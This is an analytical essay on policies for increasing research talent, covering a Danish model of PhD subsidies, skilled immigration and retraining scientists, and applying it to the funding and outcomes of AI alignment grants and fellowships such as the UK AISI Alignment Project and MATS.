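In the Danish calibration *k* is about 2.2, so the exponents are roughly 0.55 and 0.45. Doubling the number of places raises total talent by only 46 percent, because average talent falls by 27 percent. Doubling the share of people who can afford a PhD raises total talent by 37 percent without adding researchers, and doubling both the share and the number of places doubles total talent.

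The three policies change different parts of this formula. An education subsidy raises *m* by covering some of the cost of a PhD, and new places raise *N*. Both are supply-side subsidies. The R&D subsidy is demand-side funding, in which the government adds to the price that companies pay researchers for ideas. This raises researchers' incomes, so more people prefer research (*r*) and researchers can buy more equipment.

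PhD places limit the number of researchers, so an R&D subsidy cannot add any, just as in Romer's extreme case. But here the higher pay attracts able people who would have chosen another career, and they take places that would have gone to weaker students.

### The Danish reform

Danish men take an intelligence test for military service at about 18. Akcigit and colleagues linked the scores of roughly 500,000 men to records of their education, earnings, fathers' incomes and patents. A man with a median score had about a 0.5 percent chance of ever starting a PhD, against 6 or 7 percent for a man in the top percentile. Sons of richer fathers were more likely to start one, after accounting for test scores. Even among men in the top 1 percent of scores whose fathers were among the richest 5 percent, about 90 percent never started a PhD.

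Seven of the model's parameters were chosen to match seven facts about Denmark, mostly from before 2002, so its fit to those facts is unsurprising. A reform that began in 2002 provided a better test. The government told universities to raise their yearly intake of PhD students from about 1,200 to 2,400, mainly in science, technology and medicine, and they did so by about 2012. The government also paid for more PhD grants and subsidized companies' R&D.

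Before the reform, the average PhD student scored at the 83rd percentile. Over the next ten years, the average fell by about six points. Universities were already admitting the strongest applicants, so they filled the new places with weaker ones. Given the same places and spending, the model also produced a six-point fall. The larger intakes produced more patents in total but fewer per person.

This is an impressive match, but it doesn't test each policy separately. In the model, doubling the places alone would have lowered the average student from the 83rd percentile to about the 66th. The match therefore holds only if the grants and R&D subsidies offset most of that drop by attracting abler applicants. They may have, but Denmark introduced all these policies at once, and something else could have raised the number of good applicants. The scores also cover only men, and a test taken at 18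 is a rough guide to who will be good at research.

### What the same money buys

Akcigit and colleagues then used the model to compare policies. A 10 percent R&D subsidy costs about 0.25 percent of GDP, so they simulated spending that amount on each policy separately.

| Use of 0.25 percent of GDP | Rise in long-run growth rate | Average PhD student's test percentile |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | None | 83rd |
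| R&D subsidy | 6.4% | 84th |
| Education subsidy | 9.6% | 87th |
| New PhD places | 3.8% | 78th |

Growth would rise from a baseline of 1 percent a year to 1.064 percent with the R&D subsidy and 1.096 percent with the education subsidy. After 30 years at those rates, the economy would be about 1 percent larger with the education subsidy than with the R&D subsidy.

New places do worst because they bring in weaker students. Even 3.8 percent may be too high, because in the model everyone who finishes a PhD gets a research career. A country where graduates wait years for a post would gain less.

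The R&D subsidy's effect on growth depends partly on equipment. If research needed no equipment, the subsidy would raise growth by 3.9 percent instead of 6.4. The subsidy is also an expensive way to recruit the ablest people, because it is proportional to a researcher's income and so costs the government most for the highest earners. Subsidizing a PhD costs the same whoever takes it.

The best mix depends on the budget. If the budget is below 0.6 percent of GDP, all of it should go to education subsidies. At 1 percent, the best split is 58 percent for education and 42 percent for R&D. New PhD places aren't worth paying for until the budget reaches about 1.2 percent of GDP. At 2 percent, the best split is 35 percent for education, 46 percent for R&D and 19 percent for new PhD places.

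Spending on education rises from 0.58 to 0.70 percent of GDP as the budget grows, even though its share of the budget falls. The rise is slow because, once the government covers the full cost for everyone seeking a PhD, the rest of the money has to go toward attracting people who would rather do something else or making room for more students.

### Who can't afford a PhD?

The result for education subsidies depends heavily on how many able people can't afford a doctorate. Akcigit and colleagues estimate this indirectly, by assuming that most people in the model can afford a PhD only if their parents earn at least the average income. Most parents earn less than that, because a few very high incomes pull the average up. Akcigit and colleagues conclude that only about a third of potential PhD students can afford to study, and that people who are able and willing but too poor outnumber actual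 researchers by two to one.

This seems too pessimistic for Denmark. They defend it by counting lost income as part of the cost, since Danish PhD students earn 74 percent as much as similar people in other work. But someone who turns down a PhD because it pays a quarter less may simply prefer the money. However, a father's income still predicted who started a PhD after they accounted for whether the parents had PhDs, so something about growing up with less money does seem to matter.

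If only a third of able people can afford a PhD, a subsidy that completely removed this financial barrier would raise researchers' total talent by 64 percent, before allowing for the taxes needed to fund it. If four fifths can afford one, the gain is 11 percent, and if everyone can, the subsidy has no effect. At some point as that share rises from a third to everyone, the R&D subsidy becomes the better policy.

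Akcigit and colleagues expect education subsidies to work better in more unequal countries. That is probably right, but the subsidy has to reach people at the stage where lack of money stops them. Bell and colleagues' work on inventors implies that this stage mostly comes before college in the United States. If so, extra doctoral stipends might do less there than Akcigit and colleagues' model suggests, even though the country is more unequal than Denmark.

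### Nine years to catch up

An R&D subsidy starts to work at once because existing researchers can buy more equipment. An education subsidy changes only who becomes a researcher, and careers in the model last 40 years on average, so only about a fifth of researchers are new after nine years. By about then, however, the education subsidy already raises growth by more than an R&D subsidy of the same cost.

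The size of the economy takes longer to catch up, because growth has been slower for those nine years. If the gap in growth rates keeps changing at the same pace, the education subsidy makes up the lost ground after about 18 years. The wait may be longer, because the model's delay comes mainly from one generation of researchers replacing another, while a 2020 version of the paper also included the years needed to train researchers.

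A government that evaluated both policies after five years would conclude that the R&D subsidy was better, and might cancel the supply policy that would eventually have done more. Van Reenen points out that supply-side policies tend to work in the long run, which makes them harder to evaluate, and that economists have studied them less.

Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019), in *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, rated innovation policies partly by how soon they work. They call the ratings "admittedly subjective". These are the ones most relevant here, as Van Reenen (2022) later presented them:

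| Policy | When it works | Quality of evidence | Effect on inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D tax credits | Short run | High | Increases it |
| Direct R&D grants | Medium run | Medium | Increases it |
| Skilled immigration | Short to medium run | High | Reduces it |
| More science and engineering students | Long run | Medium | Reduces it |
| Exposing children to invention | Long run | Medium | Reduces it |

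The article's text is slightly more favorable to grants and lists direct public funding among the policies that work best in the short run. Either way, the order matches the Danish model, in which research funding works sooner than education.

The tax credit's high rating may overstate how much extra research it buys. Bloom and colleagues conclude that when the cost of R&D falls by 10 percent, companies eventually do at least 10 percent more of it. Suppose a credit covers a tenth of the cost, and companies raise their research from 100 million dollars to 110 million. The government then pays 11 million for an extra 10 million of research, or about 91 cents of extra research per dollar. But part of the extra spending may go to higher pay, and studies of whole economies disagree about how much. Companies also relabel other spending as research, as many did in China after a change in the tax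 rules. Still, patents, productivity and jobs also rise some time after a tax credit, so higher pay and relabeling can't explain all of the increase.

### Immigration is faster than training

Skilled immigration is the only supply-side policy in the table that works before the long run, because immigrants have already trained abroad. In the earlier example of a field with 1,000 researchers and a supply elasticity of 0.5, adding 100 people to the pool gives the field 66 more researchers, wherever those people come from. Training them at $147,000 each, the price of a three-year NIH fellowship, costs the government about $220,000 per additional researcher, while admitting them on visas costs it close to nothing.

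Immigration also weakens the trade-off between the number of researchers and their ability, because the country chooses from a much larger pool. The Danish model leaves out this effect because it includes no researchers from abroad. Akcigit and colleagues suggest recruiting foreign talent as a way around the domestic limits they found.

Skilled immigration can grow quickly. The number of H-1B visas issued each year, the main temporary US visas for skilled workers, rose from about 52,000 in 1991 to nearly 175,000 in 2015. Bloom and colleagues attribute the growth to universities, nonprofit research institutes and government laboratories, which were exempt from the annual quota. According to Van Reenen, immigrants make up about 14 percent of the American workforce but hold 52 percent of its doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics and account for about a quarter of its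 patents.

Most studies he reviews find that skilled immigration increases innovation. Hunt and Gauthier-Loiselle (2010) compared American states from 1940 to 2000 and found that when immigrant college graduates' share of the population rose by one percentage point, patents per person rose by 9 to 18 percent. Kerr and Lincoln (2010) used changes in the number of H-1B visas and also found a positive effect, which they attributed to the immigrants' own inventions. Bernstein and colleagues (2018) studied what happened to an inventor's colleagues after the inventor died, and found that immigrants help native inventors too. This is a good test because a death is unlikely to depend on how well the team was doing.

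Restricting immigration seems to have had the opposite effect. In the 1920s the United States introduced immigration quotas that were much stricter for Italians, for example, than for Swedes. Moser and San (2019) found that the quotas discouraged southern and eastern European scientists from coming, and that American invention fell as a result.

Evidence from the H-1B visa lottery is less encouraging. Doran, Gelber and Isen (2015) compared companies that won visas with companies that lost, and found smaller effects than Kerr and Lincoln had. This evidence deserves a lot of weight because a lottery is usually the most reliable method. But it measures what one more visa does for one company. A company that loses may hire somebody else, and the comparison leaves out any benefit to other companies. The results therefore cast doubt on the largest estimates, but they don't show that immigration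 does little for the country.

Immigrants also need somewhere to work, as the experience of the Soviet mathematicians showed. Van Reenen warns that looser immigration rules face severe political problems, so the cheapest policy may also be the hardest to pass.

A government also has to decide whether it wants more invention at home or just wants a problem solved, wherever that happens. If it wants more invention at home, a scientist who arrives from abroad is a clear gain. If it just wants the problem solved, the scientist adds only what they couldn't have done in the country they left, which may be a lot if they had no funding or colleagues there, or nothing if they moved from one good laboratory to another.

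### Applying the model to a small field

AI alignment is a field of the second kind, since a method that makes AI systems safer is useful no matter where it is discovered. Denmark's percentages don't carry over to alignment because they measure economic growth. They also assume that people outside research produce no ideas, but many of the people who could move into alignment already do research in another field.

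The formula for total talent is more useful. Suppose a mentorship program has 100 places and chooses the best of 1,000 applicants. If talent is distributed as it is in Denmark and the program can identify the best applicants, doubling its places without attracting more applicants lowers its trainees' average ability by 27 percent. If applications from equally able people also double, average ability doesn't fall. An economy can't easily double the number of people who want to do research, but a field that most computer scientists have never considered might double its applicants by advertising. A funder should be wary of adding places faster than good applications arrive. If the program is bad at picking the best applicants, though, the people it rejects are nearly as good as those it accepts, so expanding lowers trainees' average ability less.

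The model's distinction between people who can't afford to study and people who prefer other work matters here too. A modest stipend may be enough for a graduate who can't go six months without an income. It won't do much for a highly paid engineer at an AI company who can afford the training but doesn't want the pay cut. To attract that engineer, a funder has to offer better pay for years, which is expensive for the same reason that R&D subsidies are.

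Demand-side funding may also work better in alignment than in the Danish economy, because experiments on large AI models need a lot of computing. When equipment is 28 percent of research spending, a 10 percent R&D subsidy immediately raises output by about 4 percent, before taxes and before any new researchers arrive. If equipment were half of research spending, the immediate gain would be 10 percent. This assumes that suppliers can provide more computing at the same price, which may not be true when AI companies are buying all they can.

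A small field needn't wait nine years, which is a long time in a field where AI systems may soon do part of the research. The delay in the model comes from the slow replacement of people with 40-year careers. If a field doubles in size in three years, at least half of its researchers are new by then, so a policy that attracts abler people could change the field within a few years.

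## Can scientists be drawn from other fields, and at what cost?

A field can double in three years only if most of its recruits learned to do research elsewhere, because training a scientist from the beginning takes most of a decade, while retraining one may take months. A physicist who changes fields already knows how to read technical papers, test an idea and recognize a bad result. As with an immigrant scientist, somebody else has paid for that education.

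Moving still has a price. Some of the physicist's expertise is useless in the new field, she produces little while she learns, and the old field loses the research she would have done there. Let her research be worth $v_0$ a year in the old field and $v_1$ a year in the new one. If learning takes *L* years and the funder cares about results over the next *H* years, the move is worthwhile when

$$\frac{v_1}{v_0} > \frac{H}{H-L}$$

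If a scientist needs six months to learn a new field, her work there has to be worth only 11 percent more per year than her old work for the switch to break even over five years. If she needs two years, it has to be worth 67 percent more. A student who starts a six-year doctorate today won't finish within those five years.

The loss to the old field may be much smaller than $v_0$. When many qualified people are waiting for posts, as in the American life sciences in the 1990s, a scientist who leaves makes room for someone else, and the field loses only the difference in value between her research and her replacement's. The field loses all of her research if employers can't fill their posts. A government that wants to retrain scientists should therefore recruit first from fields with long queues for posts, where it will also find more people willing to leave.

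### The price of a small change of direction

Research funders often try to steer scientists with money. NIH runs open competitions, in which scientists propose whatever they like, but it also issues calls for work on a particular disease, method or population. According to LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), these targeted calls have become more popular, and funders had long assumed that scientists would adjust their research to fit them.

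In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) tested that assumption by comparing potential applicants' published abstracts with the research objectives in each call, using data from 2002 to 2009. According to ACSH, an American science-advocacy group, scientists counted as close to a call if they used much of the same terminology.

Myers then modeled the decision to apply. A scientist is more likely to apply when more money is offered and less likely when the topic is farther from her past work. Her choice also depends on how many competitors she expects, since each one lowers her chance of winning. After estimating how strongly scientists respond to money and to distance, Myers could express distance as a sum of money.

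According to the abstract of the paper's 2018 version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra million dollars a year. Myers calls a move of that size qualitatively small. This implies that a scientist who would work on a familiar topic for about 333,000 dollars a year wanted 1.33 million to work on a slightly different one. A move of two standard deviations would take 5.3 million dollars a year if each further one also quadrupled the price, or 2.3 million if each added a million. Neither number is reliable, because Myers estimated the price of small moves, and a biologist who took up AI alignment would be making a big one.

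The extra million pays for staff and experiments rather than going to the scientist personally, so the funder gets a larger project on the subject it chose. This is why Myers could find large switching costs and still conclude, in 2018, that targeted and open research were about equally good value. The published version is more favorable to targeted calls because the scientists who pursued them were more productive, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

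But that last gain may not extend beyond the targeted calls to NIH as a whole. Highly productive scientists would probably have won ordinary grants without the call, so NIH gains from attracting them only if they achieve more on the call's subject than they would have on one of their own.

Alignment may also be able to recruit more cheaply. Myers studied biomedical scientists, many of whom run laboratories with staff and equipment that suit one line of work. A mathematician or an economist has less to abandon and needs less money to begin with, so even quadrupling their budget doesn't cost much. Myers's estimate is also of what would move scientists in general, whereas a small field needs only the few hundred who are already curious about it, and they will move for much less than their colleagues would.

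### Mathematicians who moved without being paid

Competition can also make scientists change research topics. In *Cognitive Mobility* (2015), Borjas and Doran found that after the Soviet émigrés arrived, American mathematicians moved away from the fields that received large numbers of them (also discussed in NBER's *Labor Market Mobility in "Idea Space"*, 2013).

The mathematicians moved away from fields that had gained brilliant newcomers, so competition evidently mattered more to them than the chance to learn from new colleagues and build on their ideas.

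Borjas and Doran's earlier study of the same influx makes it unlikely that moving was easy. The Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet research went on to publish fewer papers. If they could easily have taken up neighboring topics, they would have left the crowded fields and their output would hardly have fallen. Some of the decline must have come from lost jobs, though, so it doesn't measure how hard it was to switch. These moves were also all within a single discipline, between subjects that share much of their training, and moving from algebra to the safety of language models is a bigger change.

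If a funder brought 30 economists into one area of alignment research, the newcomers might likewise push some of the existing researchers into other areas. This risk is smaller in a young field with more open problems than people.

### An alignment fund for people new to alignment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, tried to recruit from other disciplines with project grants. In July 2025 it opened the Alignment Project, a fund of about 15 million pounds run with other governments, companies and philanthropies. The UK government's call, *The Alignment Project*, welcomed experts and people "just beginning to explore" the subject, and said the work would need researchers "who may have never considered this topic before".

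AISI also made the subject easier to approach. It organized its research agenda, *Our priority research areas*, into questions for each discipline and advised readers to go straight to their own. According to *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, it focused on areas that it thought AI safety researchers underrated. In Myers's terms, this shortens the distance a scientist has to travel. An economist can keep using economics, so she wastes less of her expertise and needs less money to make the change worthwhile.

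Applying took little work. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asked for up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget, along with the team's five most relevant publications or products. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor, which gave newcomers a little retraining. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and could pay for salaries, running costs and computing. But reviewers looked for expertise and a track record, so newcomers had to be accomplished scientists in another field.

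AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, had written that about 100 of the applications were very promising and that funding them would take another £13 million to £17 million. New partners then brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection and allowed AISI to fund more of the projects that experts had already reviewed.

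The average grant is 450,000 pounds, or roughly 600,000 dollars, for the whole project. The scientists Myers studied wanted more than that in extra money every year to make a small change of topic. The fact that 800 teams applied therefore supports the view that some scientists will move for little money if the funder brings the question close to what they already do. But it doesn't show that all 800 were ready to change field, because an application took perhaps a few days to write and some applicants must have been working on alignment already.

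### How many of the 60 were new?

Descriptions of nine of the projects, published by AISI or the recipients' institutions, give a rough idea. AISI's announcement describes three, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more. The Toulouse School of Economics (TSE) describes another in *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026). Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced two, and the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, announced one.

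| Project leaders | Main background | New to alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio | AI safety | No |
| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | Safety and security of AI models | No |
| Van Roy | Reinforcement learning | Partly |
| Duchi, with Johari and Van Roy | Statistics and machine learning | Partly |
| Kong | Statistics and machine learning | Partly |
| Jiang | Statistics and machine learning | Partly |
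| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | Economics | Probably |
| Smolin and Dworczak | Economics | Probably |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | Physics and the theory of neural networks | Probably |

The entries in the last column are judgments about careers, and someone who knew these scientists well might change one or two. Three of the nine projects are led by people known mainly for work outside AI. Another four are led by people who already worked on machine learning, but not chiefly on alignment. If the other 51 projects were similar, about 20 of the 60 would have gone to newcomers if only the first group counts, and about 47 if both do.

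They may not be similar. AISI chose its three examples to show the range of the portfolio, so it had reason to include an economist and a physicist. Even in a random sample of nine, three newcomers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from under 10 percent to 70 percent. It is fairly safe to say that the fund reached well beyond the existing field, but not to give a single figure for the share of newcomers.

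Counting project leaders also leaves out most of the people the grants pay. The ELLIS Institute's grant supports five researchers full time for two years. If a researcher costs 100,000 pounds a year, 27 million pounds would pay for about 135 people for two years, minus whatever is spent on computing. Many of them will be doctoral students and postdocs, and some will be new to alignment even when their professor isn't. The Alignment Project may therefore bring more newcomers into the field through its junior posts than through its well-known project leaders.

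### New research or a new label?

A newcomer's project may not add to the total amount of research. Silverstein and Ganguli will test a method for training AI systems that Silverstein and a colleague had already developed. Jiang will study rare failures of language models by adapting statistical tools that other fields use for rare events. A skeptic could say that such applicants relabel research they were already doing to fit a subject that has funding, much as companies relabel ordinary spending to claim a tax credit.

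Some of this is harmless, because if a training method makes AI systems more predictable, it doesn't matter why anyone invented it. The grant is wasted only if the scientist would have done the same work without it. AISI's *Grants* says that proposals to another program, the Challenge Fund, should offer research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The published first-stage criteria for the Alignment Project were relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the strength of the team, and none of them covers whether the work would happen without the grant.

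### No second round in 2026

When AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it said a second round would open that summer. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gave the same date. By August, AISI had stated in *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and a similar program was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to run other academic grant programs.

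The notice gives no reason. Members of the AISI team that ran the fund, including Irving, have since founded the research organization Resolution. Its launch announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, says it aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It has received a philanthropic grant more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The departures may have made a second round harder to run, but that is a guess.

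How long funding lasts affects whether scientists move to a new field and whether they stay. A scientist who changes subject bears most of the cost at the start and recovers it over her years in the new field. Suppose the move costs her the equivalent of 100,000 pounds in delayed papers and lost standing. That is 10,000 pounds a year if she expects ten years of funding and 50,000 if she expects two, so a short program has to offer much better terms to attract her. When the money ends, a professor can return to her old subject without losing her job, and she has good reason to if nobody will fund the new one.

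Resolution could employ some of the people the fund attracted, and it is asking theorists to apply. One of its founders, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post to work on alignment. But Resolution will compete with university groups for the same researchers, including those the Alignment Project pays.

### Paying the person to switch

Other programs pay for people to learn. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, runs a fellowship of about three months for researchers from other disciplines, such as biology, neuroscience and philosophy. Fellows receive a stipend and work with a mentor on a question that links their subject to AI. MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program also offer mentors, but they don't aim specifically at people from other sciences. ARENA, in London, teaches the machine-learning skills needed for experiments on AI models. It runs four-to-five-week courses for about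 30 people and covers their travel and housing.

PIBBSS mainly gives people time to find out whether their expertise is useful in alignment, which suits those who have ideas to contribute but know little about the field. ARENA teaches technical skills to people who lack them. A physicist who can already program may need only a few weeks of teaching before she can run useful experiments. ARENA publishes its teaching material online, so the most determined students could learn much of it at home, and the course adds most for people who would have given up halfway through studying alone.

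Retraining scientists also risks losing them to other work, which project grants largely avoid. Someone who learns to train large AI models and study their inner workings becomes more attractive to every company that builds them, and most of those jobs are not in alignment. A biologist who learns how her work on evolution bears on AI gains knowledge that fewer employers want, so she has fewer reasons to leave.

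In 2027 the US Department of Energy plans to offer fellowships to 100 doctoral candidates who will train in AI without leaving their own science, according to UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*. Each will spend one summer at a national laboratory and another at a company. The department has set aside 20 million dollars to launch the program, or 200,000 dollars a fellow, compared with the 434 million it is spending on 297 research grants in the first year. It wants the fellows to finish in four years instead of the usual six or seven, and their universities will be responsible if they don't. The program is meant to advance the use of AI in science, not to make AI safe, but a similar fellowship in alignment would let students keep the expertise they would lose by changing fields completely.

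### Grants or retraining?

The average Alignment Project grant costs 450,000 pounds. If between a third and seven ninths of the grants went to newcomers, the fund spent between 580,000 and 1.35 million pounds for each new project leader. A three-month fellowship is far cheaper. If one costs 25,000 pounds in all, and one fellow in five takes up alignment because of it, each additional researcher costs 125,000 pounds. Even if only one in 20 did, the cost would be 500,000 pounds, still below the lowest figure for the grants.

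This comparison is unfair to the grants, because they also buy research. At 100,000 pounds a year for each researcher, the average grant pays for four and a half years of work. The former fellow has done only three months of research and now needs a job. Employing her for two years brings the total cost to 325,000 pounds, or about 162,000 for each year of research, which is worse value than the grant. Over ten years, the cost falls to about 112,000 a year. Retraining is therefore a good investment only if people stay for a long time, which depends largely on whether someone keeps funding the research.

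Applications to the Alignment Project also suggest that the field needed retraining less in 2025 than one might expect. Irving counted about 100 promising applications, but the fund had money for perhaps half of them, and AISI turned down 41 of its 101 shortlisted proposals. Some of those 41 may have been too weak to fund at any budget, but if even half were good, an extra pound would have bought more research if spent on grants than on retraining courses, because capable people had already offered to do the work.

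However, most of those applicants already had posts, and many would have spent only part of their time on alignment. Retraining looks like a better way to get people who will make alignment their career, because it reaches researchers who have not yet settled into a subject. Fellowships for these researchers would work best alongside grants that last longer than two years, so that the groups that win the grants can hire the fellows.

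AISI could test part of this cheaply, because it has the names of the 60 teams it funded and the 41 it shortlisted and turned down. In 2029 it could count how many people from each group were publishing on alignment. The funded teams were probably stronger to begin with, so the gap would overstate the effect of the money. But a small gap would mean either that the rejected scientists had moved into alignment without the grant or that the funded ones had already returned to their old fields.

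## What have alignment fellowships and mentorship programs achieved?

In most alignment fellowships, people who aren't yet established in the field do research under someone who is. One of the best known is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. It has had 631 participants since late 2021, according to its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. It publishes more about its applicants and alumni than most similar programs, so much of the evidence on alignment fellowships consists of MATS's figures about itself.

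Philanthropists pay for most of this work. MATS says it could not run its upcoming programs without funding from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Like governments, these donors can choose between funding projects and funding people.

### How MATS picks its fellows

In summer 2026, MATS offered places to 126 of its 2,203 applicants, or 5.7 percent. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers at each step.

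| Stage | People left | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Met a minimum standard | 1,991 | A language model |
| Scored high enough to approach mentors | 804 | Language models and a formula |
| Got a test or interview | 519 | Mentors |
| Made a mentor's ranked list | 189 | Mentors |
| Got an offer | 126 | Mentors' rankings |

Most applicants chose the empirical track, which involves running experiments on AI models. Language models graded their research skills (*R*), technical skills (*T*) and soft skills (*P*), and MATS combined the grades into one score:

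$$S = 0.50\,m\,R + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,P$$

The multiplier *m* is 1 if the applicant's experience directly matches the mentors' topics, 0.85 if it comes from an adjacent area and 0.6 if it comes from a distant one. Even with top marks, an applicant from a distant field therefore scores 80 percent as much as an equally rated applicant from the right one, which is a serious handicap when only 40 percent of the people scored in this track advance.

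Relevant experience probably helps predict who will do good research within twelve weeks. But, like NIH's scoring, the formula favors people whose careers a fellowship is least likely to change. MATS does invite technical researchers with no machine learning background to apply, and mentors can choose them if they get past the scoring.

Competition has increased. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, once put its acceptance rate at about 15 percent. Some of the applicants are the same people trying again, though. In summer 2026, 569 had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

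### Three months, then up to a year

According to MATS's *Winter 2026*, fellows work full time for 10 to 12 weeks on a project they develop with one or more mentors, becoming more independent as they go. Each fellow also has a research manager, who helps define the project and keep it moving. Fellows who show promise can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS accepts more than 80 percent of fellows into the extension, so a typical fellow spends much more time there than in the main program.

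MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 about what employers wanted, and reports that they trusted the word of someone who had worked with a candidate more than they trusted credentials, interviews or publications. A mentor who has supervised a fellow for three months can give such a reference. Some employers thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research.

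A fellowship can therefore be useful to employers even if it teaches very little, because it saves them the cost of finding good people. This benefit doesn't appear in a count of additional researchers. The savings also give employers a reason to pay for part of the program.

### Most of the itemized money buys computing

MATS states the stipend and computing budget in its calls for applications, but not the full cost per fellow. The table converts monthly amounts into totals for each cohort, at 4.33 weeks per month.

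| Cohort | Weeks | Stipend | Computing | Total | Share spent on computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 | $15,000 | $12,000 | $27,000 | 44% |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 | $11,500 | $18,500 | $30,000 | 62% |
| Winter 2027, non-technical | 12 | $17,700 | up to $22,200 | up to $39,900 | up to 56% |
| Winter 2027, technical | 12 | $17,700 | up to $44,300 | up to $62,000 | up to 71% |

The terms come from MATS's announcements for summer 2026, autumn 2026 and winter 2027. The maximum MATS will spend on a technical fellow has more than doubled in two cohorts, and over 90 percent of the increase is for computing. MATS exists to train people, but its technical fellowship now also serves as a small research grant for a few months.

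The program's computing budget makes it less vulnerable to Romer's objection. Money for computing doesn't bid up researchers' pay, though the program does compete with AI companies for computers. The budget also partly explains fellows' papers. An equally able student with no money for experiments might have published less, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of the mentoring.

MATS also provides housing, meals, travel, offices and staff, but its calls for applications don't include what these cost. Mentors volunteer, but their time still costs their employers money. If a mentor earns $500,000 for 2,000 hours a year and gives a fellow four hours a week, twelve weeks of mentoring cost about $12,000, nearly as much as the summer stipend.

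The extension probably costs more than the main program. If it pays the autumn rate of $13,000 a month, six to twelve months would cost $78,000 to $156,000. If 80 percent of fellows continue, for an average of nine months, stipends and computing would average about $124,000 per fellow across the main program and the extension.

### A company, a part-time program and a doctoral center

The AI company Anthropic launched its own Fellows Program at the end of 2024, with its researchers as mentors. At launch it offered each fellow $2,100 a week for six months, plus about $10,000 a month for computing and other research costs. The total was about $115,000 per fellow, slightly more than half of it for research costs. Anthropic has reported that over 40 percent of its first cohort later joined the company full time.

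Anthropic can watch candidates work for six months before it hires them, so its fellowship program makes sense as recruitment even if it adds nobody to the field. A government has little reason to pay for something a company will fund anyway. But Anthropic chooses the mentors and, through them, most of the topics. Some of the fellows it hired might also otherwise have joined a university or a public institute.

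SPAR, run by the nonprofit Kairos, is part-time and mostly remote, so it can take many more people than a full-time, in-person program. In 2025 it had more than 300 mentees, and its mentors included researchers from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and RAND, according to Kairos. By 2026, Kairos expected to accept well over 500 mentees in a single round. In what it called a shallow retrospective, Kairos found around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after one of its programs.

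Kairos had trained more than 600 people in its first year alone, so those 80 were at most 13 percent of its alumni. Many of the others may still be students. Kairos believes it was the main route into the field for a very large fraction of the 80. If that is true of half of them, the programs brought perhaps six or seven people into the field for every 100 they trained. That could still be a good result, because a part-time mentee costs so little.

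UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British government's main research funder, supports a slower training route through SAINTS, a University of York center for doctoral training in the safety of AI systems. SAINTS takes about a dozen students a year, from subjects including computer science, philosophy and law, for four-year doctorates. They study how to show that AI-controlled systems such as driverless vehicles are safe, which overlaps with alignment but covers much more.

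At UKRI's minimum stipend for 2025–26, £20,780 a year, a SAINTS student would receive about £83,000 ($110,000) over four years. That excludes tuition and supervision, but it is less than the stipend and computing cost for an average MATS fellow with an extension. The first SAINTS students started in autumn 2024 and won't finish until about 2028, so the program has no career outcomes to report yet. Its students will enter the field years later than MATS fellows who start at the same time.

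### Where the alumni went

MATS says that 75 percent of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, down from about 80 percent of 446 alumni in its announcement for summer 2026. The decline may only mean that many recent fellows are still looking for work. MATS also counts more than 220 papers with over 19,000 citations, or about one paper for every three fellows.

According to the same announcement, around 10 percent of alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for dangerous behavior. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, believes it almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS, because its founders needed to know and trust one another before starting it. MATS publishes his statement on its own website, so it isn't neutral evidence, but unlike an employment rate, it describes how the program caused a result.

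MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025 about what had helped them. The 123 respondents are probably more successful and more attached to the program than other alumni, and MATS warns that the results are biased upward.

| How MATS helped | Alumni who named it |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
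| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skills ranked first, but résumés and references together got 51 mentions, compared with 32 for skills. A better résumé helps a fellow get a job over another candidate, but it helps the field only if the employer ends up with a better researcher or fills the job sooner.

MATS followed up with 18 people about five months after its spring 2024 extension and found that 11 (61 percent) worked full time in AI safety and three had no job. That group is too small to show much, especially about a program that has since grown several times over.

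### Alumni who make AI more powerful

Leakage of trained researchers into other work can do more damage in alignment than in biology. A biologist who leaves research for a bank is a loss to biology, but a former alignment fellow who works on making AI systems more capable speeds up the technology that the fellowship's funders worry about. MATS lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta among its alumni's employers, and some of those alumni work on safety teams while others don't.

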